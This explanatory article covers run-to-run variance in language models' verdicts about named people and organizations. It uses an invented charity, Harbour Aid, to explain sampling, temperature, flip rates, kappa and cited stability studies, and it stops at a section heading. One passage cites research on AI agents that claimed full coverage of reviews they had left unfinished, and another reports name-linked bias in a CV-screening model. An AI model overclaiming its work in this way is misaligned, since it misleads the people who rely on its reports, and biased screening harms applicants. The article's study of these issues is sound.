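# Run-to-run variance in AI verdicts about real people and organizations

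## What a verdict is and why a model can give more than one

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about politicians, companies, charities and private individuals. Many of these questions call for a judgement, such as whether a senator is honest or whether a charity deserves a donation. A model can give opposite judgements when asked the same question twice. This is called run-to-run variance. A *run* is one complete answer to one prompt, started afresh.

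Harbour Aid is an invented charity with good audits and one serious complaint against it. Someone types "Is Harbour Aid trustworthy?" into a chatbot 100 times, opening a new conversation each time and changing nothing else. Sixty of the answers are that the charity is trustworthy, and forty are that it is not. A donor would ordinarily ask once and see one answer. That answer may affect whether they give money, and they would have no sign that the other answer was possible.

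### How a model produces an answer

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, explains the mechanism. A model writes in *tokens* (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it processes the user's question and the answer so far, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

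Their worked example is a customer-service system with four possible next steps. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A decoder that always takes the most probable option looks up the order every time. A decoder that *samples* generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose share of that interval contains the number. Over many runs, it looks up the order about 64 times in 100 and denies the request about twice in 100.

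The same arithmetic can produce the split over Harbour Aid. If the whole answer depended on a single token, "trustworthy" would need a lead of only about 0.4 in raw score, because e to the power of 0.4 is roughly 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are the same as 60 to 40.

Most answers are longer than one token, and the early tokens influence the later ones. Suppose 70% of runs begin with the audits and 30% begin with the complaint. Answers that begin with the audits end in "trustworthy" 75% of the time, and answers that begin with the complaint do so 25% of the time. The overall share of "trustworthy" is then 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25, which is again 60%. Here the split between the two verdicts comes from several steps in the answer rather than from a single random choice.

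The result is an *answer distribution*, which is how often the model would give each possible verdict if someone ran the same prompt very many times. For Harbour Aid, the estimate from 100 runs is 60% "trustworthy" and 40% "not trustworthy", though another 100 runs might give 57% or 64% "trustworthy". The distribution is over verdicts rather than exact texts, which would hardly ever repeat. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10^94 continuations just 20 tokens long.

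The model forms its verdict on Harbour Aid as it writes, so neither the 40 runs nor the 60 failed to report a real opinion stored beforehand. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) offers an analogy from the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only generates answers consistent with its earlier ones and, at the reveal, generates an object that fits them. If the same reveal is run again, the chatbot can name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

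Hydari and Iqbal stress, however, that the same model, text and numerical conditions always produce the same probabilities, and that ordinary sampling adds the randomness afterwards. The model's fixed disposition towards Harbour Aid is therefore a set of odds. A setting called *temperature* makes the draw more or less random, but even the lowest setting does not guarantee identical answers, partly because the hardware that runs the model can shift the scores slightly. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge model (a language model that scores or compares texts, people or other models' answers) ran ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, and its verdict still varied on 10 of 50 comparisons.

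A split as even as Harbour Aid's is unusual. With 60/40 odds, three runs would all agree only 28% of the time. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) repeated a set of judgements about persuasion three times with eight models. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement all three times on 89.8% of items, while the least stable model, MiniMax-M2.5, did so on 58.5%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) ran a similar check on 2,939 everyday moral conflicts. Three runs matched in 96.1% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 86.6% for DeepSeek, and the instability was mostly in conflicts with more than one plausible judgement. None of these tests concerned the reputation of a real person or organization, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that Harbour Aid represents a contested minority of cases. One would expect a charity with good audits and a serious complaint to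 be among them.

### Verdicts, factual claims and reports of opinion

A *verdict* is an evaluative conclusion about a named person or organization, such as "trustworthy", "at fault" or "7 out of 10". "Harbour Aid was fined in 2023" is a factual claim rather than a verdict, and can be checked against the regulator's records. "Several donors consider Harbour Aid secretive" is not a verdict either, because it reports what other people think and can be true even if the charity is open.

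A flip in a factual claim means something different from a flip in an overall judgment. If Harbour Aid was fined in 2023 according to one run and never fined according to the next, at least one run contains an error. If one run ends in "trustworthy" and the next in "not trustworthy", both may rest on the same true facts and differ only in how much weight the complaint gets relative to the audits. Checking the records will not settle whether one of those two verdicts must still be mistaken.

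Defamation law draws these lines for human speakers. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025), facts can be proved but the truth of a value judgement cannot, and a legal duty to prove it infringes freedom of opinion. A value judgement still needs a sufficient factual basis, without which the Court treats it as excessive. By that standard, both verdicts on Harbour Aid have some factual basis. The Court has also made allowance for people who report what others say. In *Thorgeir Thorgeirson v. Iceland* (1992), it found that a journalist who had essentially reported other people's accounts of police brutality should not have had to prove them.

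Ordinary sentences do not separate the three. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the sentence "In my opinion John Jones is a liar". A person who says this implies that they know facts showing Jones told an untruth, and the words "in my opinion" do not remove that implication. The Court contrasted it with the opinion that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, which no one could prove false. "Not trustworthy" seems to fall between the two. It names no misconduct, but a donor who reads it will probably assume there was some.

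Even courts can be inconsistent about whether a statement is fact or opinion. A newspaper columnist accused a wrestling coach and a school superintendent of lying under oath. Ohio's Supreme Court treated the column as factual assertion in the coach's lawsuit in 1984, but as constitutionally protected opinion in the superintendent's lawsuit two years later.

A chatbot could write this sentence: "Harbour Aid drew a serious complaint in 2023, donors regard it as secretive, and it does not deserve their trust." The first clause makes a factual claim, the second reports an opinion, and the third gives a verdict, all in the same tone. Another run might mention the complaint but reach the opposite verdict, or reach the same verdict without mentioning what donors think.

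Real answers show the same mixture. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated answers from four AI assistants. One question, about the Hungarian politician, was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" An answer from Gemini to the Swedish broadcaster SVT made a checkable claim that a labour law allows up to 400 hours of overtime a year, used the label "slave law" without saying whose it was, and reported that critics, "including SVT", accuse Orbán of undermining democratic institutions. SVT objected that it had made no such criticism. The answer's summary said that many commentators "point out" that Orbán is dismantling liberal democracy. "Point out" implies that the claim is true, so at least in the English translation, the answer endorses the verdict while reporting other people's views.

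The journalists found that 6% of 2,709 answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact, one of the rarer faults in the study. Answers to the Orbán question were much worse than average, with 40% having a significant problem other than sourcing.

In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) describe how chatbots often moved from fact to verdict when asked how they felt about Kevin Roose. Roose is a *New York Times* technology reporter whose account of an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot spread widely in 2023. The chatbots often began with facts about his career, then made charges such as sensationalism, without offering proof.

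### What run-to-run variance is not

Two friends ask a chatbot about Harbour Aid, an invented charity, and get opposite verdicts. Random sampling may explain the difference, but so may other causes that rerunning the prompt will not remove. The figures below are also invented.

| | What differs between the answers | Harbour Aid case |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variance | Only the run | The same question gets "trustworthy" in 60 of 100 runs and "not trustworthy" in 40. |
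| Bias | Who is judged, with a tilt that remains after averaging over many runs | A charity with the same record and a different home country gets "trustworthy" in 85 of 100 runs. |
| Wording sensitivity | The phrasing, with the meaning unchanged | "Can people trust Harbour Aid?" gets a yes in 45 of 100 runs. |
| Change over time | The model, or the information it can look up | Six months and one model update later, the figure is 75. |
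| Tailoring | What the chatbot has on record about the user | For a user whose saved history mentions gifts to Harbour Aid, the figure is 80. |

Bias and run-to-run variance are independent. A model that condemned Harbour Aid in all 100 runs would have no variance but might be badly biased. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), which tested older and mostly small models, gives examples of persistent tilts for or against named people. The anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone scored +0.14 for sentiment, Donald Trump −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Adolf Hitler −0.81. Hitler's score shows that a tilt can be deserved, so calling one unfair takes further argument. But the models also showed clear patterns for fictional names, and no record of conduct could explain those.

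Wording sensitivity is harder to isolate, because a reworded question is also a new run. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, put each item to a judge model four times, twice in one wording and twice in another. They used disagreement between identical prompts to measure the judge's run-to-run noise, and attributed only the disagreement beyond that to the wording. Across 25 judge models, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks even after this correction. The correction can understate the effect of wording when a judge's verdicts already vary widely on identical prompts, because rewording can't lower agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to interpret results where a judge's agreement with itself falls below 0.90.

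*Prompting from the bench* (2025) examines how models judge whether the ordinary meaning of a term covers a given scenario. In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, different phrasings of the question produced both possible judgements. A combination counted even if only one phrasing produced a different judgement from the rest, so the figure shows how widespread the sensitivity to phrasing is, not how strong it is.

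Change over time can come from the model or from the world. The BBC found that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of its own tests, published in February and October 2025. When a chatbot searches the web, change over time is harder to distinguish from run-to-run variance, since two runs a minute apart may retrieve different pages. Hydari and Iqbal note that a developer who fixes the random numbers used in sampling still cannot keep a webpage from changing.

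Tailoring is often deliberate. Krueger and Osler point to the memory features of ChatGPT and Gemini, which adapt answers to a user's earlier conversations, so two people who type identical prompts may get different replies. Clean evidence that tailoring affects what chatbots assert is harder to find. In the EBU and BBC study, a Canadian broadcaster that asked "Is Trump starting a trade war?" was told that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while a Belgian one was told that the main target was the European Union. These answers suggest tailoring, but the Canadian one came from ChatGPT and the Belgian one from Perplexity, in different languages and with instructions to use different sources. With only one answer from each, run-to-run variance could also have contributed.

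To isolate run-to-run variance, a tester has to keep the prompt, the model version and the information the model can look up the same in every run, and give the model no history of the user. The 100 runs on Harbour Aid meet these conditions, and the answers still split 60 to 40.

One could defend the split as acceptable uncertainty, since the evidence about Harbour Aid is mixed and so are the verdicts. One could also call it dishonest, because each user reads "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy" without learning how easily the model could have given the other answer. Harbour Aid could also object that the split is unfair, because whether it gets a particular donation may depend on a random number. The question is whether one of these descriptions is right or the truth is a mixture of them.

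## How to measure the instability of a verdict

The instability of a verdict depends partly on how large the split between answers is. Researchers measure the split in several ways, and the same 100 answers about Harbour Aid score 0.40, 0.48 or 0.97 depending on the measure.

### The flip rate

The *flip rate* is the chance that two runs of the same prompt give different verdicts. Suppose a model calls a charity trustworthy with probability p, and not trustworthy with probability 1 − p. Two runs can differ in two ways. The first can be favourable and the second unfavourable, which has probability p(1 − p), or the reverse can happen, which has the same probability. Adding the two gives:

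flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

For Harbour Aid, p is 0.6, so the flip rate is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If two donors each ask once, they get opposite verdicts almost half the time. For a charity with a 95/5 split, the flip rate is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so about one pair of donors in ten would get opposite verdicts.

The flip rate of a yes/no verdict is highest, at 0.5, when the runs split evenly. It changes little near an even split, so Harbour Aid's flip rate of 0.48 is barely different from that of a coin toss. The flip rate also doesn't show which verdict is more common, since a charity that the model condemns in 60% of runs has the same flip rate as Harbour Aid.

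With more than two possible verdicts, the flip rate is one minus the sum of the verdicts' squared probabilities. *Pinned and Still Unstable* gives two thirds as the maximum for three verdicts, which occurs when all three are equally likely. A tester who adds a category such as "mostly trustworthy" can therefore raise the flip rate without any change in the model.

Testers don't know p exactly, so they estimate the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. The 100 runs on Harbour Aid form 4,950 pairs, of which 60 × 40 = 2,400 disagree, or 48.5%.

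Some researchers define the flip rate differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it as the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict. By that definition, Harbour Aid's flip rate is 40% rather than 48%, and the 95/5 charity's is 5% rather than 9.5%. Readers who compare flip rates across papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

### Unanimity, entropy and kappa

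The *unanimity rate* is the share of items on which every run gives the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. A charity whose verdicts split 95/5 would look unanimous in 86% of three-run tests, 60% of ten-run tests and fewer than 1% of hundred-run tests. A nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split also count the same, because neither is unanimous.

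If a yes/no verdict comes out "yes" with probability p, the chance that three runs don't all match is 3p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times the flip rate (the chance that two runs differ). The figures in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* fit this well. GPT-5.5 failed to give three matching judgements on 10.2% of items, which implies a flip rate of 6.8%. Any two of its runs agreed on at least 92.8% of items, so they differed on at most 7.2%.

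*Normalized entropy* measures how widely the verdicts spread over the available categories. If there are K categories with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the formula is:

normalized entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

The result is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if all K verdicts are equally common. Harbour Aid scores 0.97 and the 95/5 charity scores 0.29. The score depends heavily on how many verdicts the tester offers. If the tester had offered five and the model had still split 60/40 between two of them, Harbour Aid would have scored 0.42. Entropy also does not measure how far apart the verdicts are. A split between "trustworthy" and "mostly trustworthy" scores the same as a split between "trustworthy" and "fraudulent".

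The last common measure, *kappa*, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa corrects raw agreement across any fixed number of runs for chance agreement. Chance agreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from all verdicts on all items would match. Suppose a model rates many charities twice and agrees with itself on 95% of them. If half of its verdicts are "trustworthy", chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.90. If 95% of its verdicts are "trustworthy", chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.47, although the flip rate is 5% in both cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation".

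Correcting for chance agreement can change which model looks steadier. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had higher raw agreement between runs than GPT-4o-mini (at least 96.2% against at least 94.2%) but a lower kappa (0.888 against 0.900). Gemini had judged about 80% of all replies persuasive, so more of its agreement could have come by chance. Kappa is also less useful for studying one organization, because with only one item in the pool, chance agreement is about equal to observed agreement. Kappa is then near zero for both Harbour Aid and the 95/5 charity.

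None of these measures shows whether a verdict is right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used panels of model runs to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its customers. On 31 tests that had both a unanimous prediction and a prediction from an earlier round, the two matched every time. Yet the unanimous predictions did no better than chance against the real results, with a kappa of −0.10. The sample was small, but it shows that predictions can be perfectly repeatable and still have no measurable skill.

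### How many runs a test needs

A few identical answers don't show that a verdict is stable. If the less common verdict has probability q, the chance that it never appears in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the probability of the unseen verdict. For ten runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. A model that calls a charity trustworthy in all ten runs might therefore still call it untrustworthy about a quarter of the time.

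| Unanimous runs | The other verdict could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% of runs |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Three unanimous runs don't even establish which verdict is more common. When many runs all agree, 3 divided by the number of runs is approximately the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of differing verdicts.

These limits apply to a single person or organization. A study that runs thousands of items three times each can estimate the average instability well, but it provides little information about any particular item.

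When the runs do split, the standard error of the estimate of p is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.05 for Harbour Aid's 100 runs. The 95% range runs from roughly 50% to 70% "trustworthy", so the test only just shows that most runs would return the favourable verdict. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 370 runs.

Taking a majority verdict over several runs helps much less with close splits than with lopsided ones. Yagubyan ran each of 29 comparisons 50 times, then checked how often fewer runs would have produced the same majority. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time, and eleven runs matched it 95% of the time on average. But for the 15 least stable comparisons, reaching even 90% took 15 runs, and 50 weren't enough for 95%. Harbour Aid would belong with these. If its true split is 60/40, the majority of eleven runs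 would still be "not trustworthy" about one time in four, and it would take about 65 runs to reduce that to one in twenty.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a provider stored an earlier answer and served it again, the model would look steadier than it is. *Pinned and Still Unstable* did not disable such caching in its tests, so it treats its flip rates as lower bounds.

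### Separating the run from the wording

A 60/40 split can also arise when the tester has mixed two wordings of a question. For a second invented charity, one wording gets "trustworthy" in 90% of runs and the other in 30%. If the tester uses each wording equally often, 60% of the answers are favourable overall, the same share as for Harbour Aid.

Variance makes the difference visible. Count "trustworthy" as 1 and "not trustworthy" as 0. The variance of such a verdict is p(1 − p), exactly half the flip rate, so the total here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It has two parts:

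- Within wordings, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, which average 0.15.
- Between wordings, each share lies 0.3 away from the overall 0.6, and 0.3² = 0.09.

Run-to-run variance thus accounts for 0.15 of the total variance of 0.24, or five eighths, and wording accounts for the rest. Two donors who use the same wording get opposite verdicts 30% of the time on average, compared with 48% for two donors who each choose a wording at random.

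Separating the two parts of the variance matters because more runs reduce only one of them. If a tester picks one of the two wordings at random and averages n runs, the variance of the result is 0.09 + 0.15/n. After 100 runs, the second term is only 0.0015, but the first is still 0.09. The tester then has a precise figure, near either 90% or 30%, that poorly represents how the model answers the question in general.

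*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' language, extends this method to several sources of variation at once. Every model rates every item several times under every wording, and the analysis estimates a separate variance for each source and for their combinations. The remaining variance is the run-to-run part, plus any error that the design can't explain. According to the tutorial, a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument rather than a different wording. For example, "Is Harbour Aid trustworthy with large gifts?" adds a criterion, so a different verdict in reply to it wouldn't count as instability.

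*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a related distinction. Averaging over more items, wordings and runs reduces the random variation that each contributes, but repeating the same design any number of times does not remove the effect of the chosen model, temperature and scoring method.

The size of each part depends on the task and the quantity measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the output's originality, and repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Yagubyan, who also had models score answers from 1 to 10, attributes 45% of the variance in scores to the run and 55% to differences between questions.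 However, those answers scored above 9 on average. With so little difference in quality to detect, noise was bound to account for a large share of the variance. That share would probably have been smaller with a more varied set of answers.

### Cut-offs and free text

So far the verdicts have been simple labels. In practice, a label often comes from applying a cut-off to a score or from someone's reading of a paragraph, and both steps can add flips.

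Suppose a model scores Harbour Aid out of 10, and a donation website displays "trustworthy" for any score of 7 or more. The scores average 7.15 with a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs, about what Yagubyan measured for scores of chatbot answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, 60% of runs score above 7 and 40% below. The label therefore has a flip rate of 0.48, even though the scores hardly differ. If the average fell by 0.3, those percentages would reverse. A charity with an average of 8.5 and the same standard deviation would lose the label in fewer than 1% of runs.

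A label can therefore flip even when the model's assessment is fairly steady, and anyone who sees only the labels can't tell whether it is. The scores can also jump. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models score a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, ten times each. At the higher of two temperature settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored most answers consistently for accuracy, but on a few questions it gave the same answer 1 in some runs and 0 in others, so the verdict would have flipped wherever the cut-off was set. Lau is concerned with businesses that route customers or complaints by such scores, and the same problem arises when employers score CVs.

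A forced choice works like a cut-off at zero, because even a small difference in score can decide the verdict. When Yagubyan's judge models had to choose the better of two answers, they usually picked a winner, even though the average scores they gave the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

When a chatbot answers in free text, someone has to decide what its verdict was, because it may discuss Harbour Aid for three paragraphs without using the word "trustworthy". For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two people read 100 free-form answers about personal disputes and sorted them into five verdicts, such as "no one at fault". They agreed on 66% of the answers, in a sample that deliberately included many ambiguous ones. When they only had to say whether the answer blamed the narrator, they agreed on 89%. The models also gave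 no verdict in about 21% of the free-form answers, compared with 2% or fewer when two differently arranged prompts asked for a label.

Classification errors look like flips. If a model praised a charity in every run and a classifier misread one answer in twenty, the measured flip rate would be 0.095 even though the verdict never changed. A tester can check for this by classifying the same saved text several times. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) did so with 774 reports by AI agents that had left part of a review unfinished. A judge model decided whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage. It gave the same answer in all eight readings for 91.1% of the reports. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or stayed silent, a distinction that human readers might also find difficult.

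In a second pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of one judge's answers reached the length limit before stating a verdict. Later tests required a fixed answer format, which nearly eliminated the problem. If answers are more likely to be cut off when the verdict is less stable, leaving them out makes a model look more stable than it is.

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user discuss 38 topics with 13 assistants over five turns, after which a judge model classified the assistant's final position. When they repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, the classification matched in 117, or 79.1%. The simulated user phrased things differently each time, so the assistant wasn't answering identical prompts. The classification was also uncertain, as four judge models all agreed on only 70.3%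 of a separate sample of 300 conversations. The topics included a relevant verdict, whether Brazil's president Lula is corrupt, but the 79.1% covers all topics together.

### Three studies of repeated judgement

In the first pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 comparisons of AI answers ten times each. Its verdict changed between runs on 10 of them, so its unanimity rate was 80%. Its mean flip rate was 6.4%, which averages 40 comparisons that never flipped with ten on which two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

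The full study used four judge models and ten judged models. Mean flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of prompts to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Among comparisons where a judge's verdict varied between runs, however, the flip rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge on each set of prompts it completed. The judges therefore differed mainly in how many comparisons they judged inconsistently. Differences in caching may explain part of the gap between judges.

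Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge 29 comparisons 50 times and found a higher average, with 13.6% of runs departing from the majority verdict. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of comparisons raised the average. For each judge, eight comparisons exceeded 20%, and one of those reached at least 46%. The highest value, 56%, was possible only because the judges could declare a tie.

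There are two reasons to expect a high figure here. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, as a stress test. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so a judge that favoured whichever came first would change its verdict when the order changed. Those runs did not all have the same prompt by the definition used for Harbour Aid.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* comes closest to studying verdicts about people. In it, four models each assigned blame three times in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest, giving the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of disputes, and DeepSeek V3 was the least steady, at 86.6%.

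The study uses these figures as a "noise floor" for judging other effects. Small irrelevant edits to a story changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% range for self-disagreement. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, well above that range. The first comparison is weaker than it looks, because for GPT-4.1 alone the edits changed 7.3% of verdicts against a floor of 3.9%. The floor is also too high for this purpose, because it counts any mismatch among three runs, which allows more chances for disagreement than comparing an edited story's single verdict with the original majority.

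The three headline figures measure different things, but one can convert them roughly to the chance that two runs differ.

| Study | What the models judged | Runs | Reported result | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pinned and Still Unstable*, first pilot | 50 pairs of AI answers | 10 | 6.4% mean flip rate | 6.4% |
| Yagubyan | 29 pairs of AI answers | 50 | 13.6% of runs outside the majority | About 14% to 24% |
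| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* | 2,939 personal disputes | 3 | 96.1% and 86.6% unanimous | About 3% and 9% |

The conversions in the last two rows assume that each item splits between only two verdicts. Yagubyan's result converts to a range because the average doesn't show how the flips are spread across items.

None of these studies tested verdicts about named public figures. In two of them, models chose the better of two texts, and the third concerned anonymous people whose whole story was in the prompt. A model that judges a politician or a charity may have to rely on what it learned in training or finds on the web, and its flip rate could be higher or lower. Several of the models tested were also much weaker than the best available in 2026.

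### Why totals can be stable when single verdicts are not

If a model judges 1,000 charities once each, and each has Harbour Aid's 60/40 split, about 600 will come out as trustworthy. If the model judges them all again, 95% of the time the total will fall between 570 and 630. About 480 of the charities will have changed verdict, but the total stays similar because about as many gain a good verdict as lose one.

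The same thing happened in the full study for *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Gemini's verdicts on individual answers had a flip rate of about 5%, but its top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and none of the ten models switched between beating and losing to the reference model. The order of closely matched models was less stable, with two versions of Llama swapping places in four of the ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a less consistent judge, and its top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, drawing a different one of the eight readings for each report changed the main results by less than one percentage point. Nogueira and colleagues likewise advise readers to allow an error margin of about 20% on any single verdict but to treat the totals as far more stable.

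Errors cancel this way only if they are independent and have no common direction. A model biased against foreign charities would produce a stable but biased total. Averaging across charities also doesn't make the verdict on any one charity more stable. A researcher who wants to know what share of charities a model rates as trustworthy often needs only one run per charity, but a donor who asks about Harbour Aid gets a single draw from a 60/40 split.

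## What makes the verdict change from run to run

Harbour Aid's flip rate of 0.48 does not show what causes the flips. Possible causes include the random choice of tokens, rounding in the chips' arithmetic, different search results and a switch to another model. Most of these matter only when the two verdicts are already close in probability, so a full explanation also has to cover why they are close.

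### Sampling and temperature

The temperature, T, is a number that divides each token's raw score, z, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With K tokens in the vocabulary, the formula is:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities as they are, a higher one makes them more even, and a lower one shifts probability toward the most likely token. With only two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose Harbour Aid's verdict depends on a single token, with odds of 1.5 to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the odds are the square root of 1.5, about 1.22 to 1, and at temperature 0.5 they are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1.

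| Temperature | Harbour Aid, "trustworthy" | Flip rate | 95/5 charity, "trustworthy" | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.49 | 81% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.48 | 95% | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.43 | 99.7% | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.03 | over 99.9% | about 0 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 nearly eliminates flips for the 95/5 charity but barely reduces them for Harbour Aid. The effect is stronger in a longer answer because the temperature acts on every token. In the earlier example, where 70% of runs began with the audits and the opening influenced the verdict, halving the temperature would raise the share of answers ending in "trustworthy" from 69% to 78%.

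At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so a 51/49 choice looks as settled as a 99/1 choice. This can also produce the minority verdict. Suppose 40% of runs begin with the complaint and end in "not trustworthy". Another 30% begin with the audits and 30% with the charity's history, and all of these end in "trustworthy", so the split is 60/40 in the charity's favour. At temperature zero, every run would begin with the complaint, because it is the most common opening, and end in "not trustworthy".

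### How an early choice steers the conclusion

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took an answer that GPT-3.5 wrote by always picking the most probable token. At each token, they tried the plausible alternatives and completed the answer 30 times from each one. One question asked the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of another actress's name. The completions then switched abruptly to the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

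Across seven tasks, the share of answers with at least one abrupt change of this kind ranged from 0% to 63%. Some of the turning points were trivial, such as an opening bracket. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but newer *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before answering, also depend heavily on how their output begins. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), starting with "Let" rather than "To" can change the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning.

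Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 chains of reasoning for each of 60 competition maths questions. When the first step pointed to a wrong answer, final-answer accuracy dropped by 40% on average. The drop also appeared among questions of similar difficulty, which suggests that hard questions were not the only cause. In a more direct test, the researchers took a correct piece of reasoning, changed the answer inside it to a wrong number, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct version to 28.5% with the altered one for one model, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for another.

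Models seldom reverse an early conclusion when they check it later. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In most chains, the model went from uncertainty to its final answer within a single sentence, on average near the midpoint of the chain. The models often went on to hedge and recheck, but the probability of the answer hardly changed. The questions covered maths, logic and science, and the analysis included only chains in which the reasoning had clearly helped. A judgement about a charity doesn't depend on one decisive calculation, so it may form more gradually.

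The experiment closest to a verdict on a person is in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, read a CV and decided whether an applicant for an IT job should get an interview. The researchers picked eight prompts on which its answers varied. They averaged 46% yes, an even closer split than Harbour Aid's. The researchers generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of each CV, restarted every chain from each sentence, and measured how the chance of a yes changed after different kinds of remark. Remarks that the applicant's previous job was more senior made a no much more likely. Remarks about things unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did the same. Two runs could therefore disagree about an applicant because seniority came up in only one of them.

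The applicant's name also affected which remarks appeared. The difference in how often a remark appeared for names typical of Black women and for names typical of white men correlated weakly (0.25) with the remark's effect on the decision, in the direction of a bias that earlier work had found. Branching can thus produce both variance and bias, because the remarks in any single run depend on chance, but the name changes how likely each remark is to appear.

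Some decisions form before the model starts writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Such early decisions can't explain why a verdict flips between runs, though they seem to count against branching, because two runs of the same prompt have the same internal state before the first token, apart from rounding differences. A signal at that point may show whether the model leans 60/40 or 99/1 toward a verdict, but it is the same whether the run ends in "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy".

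### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

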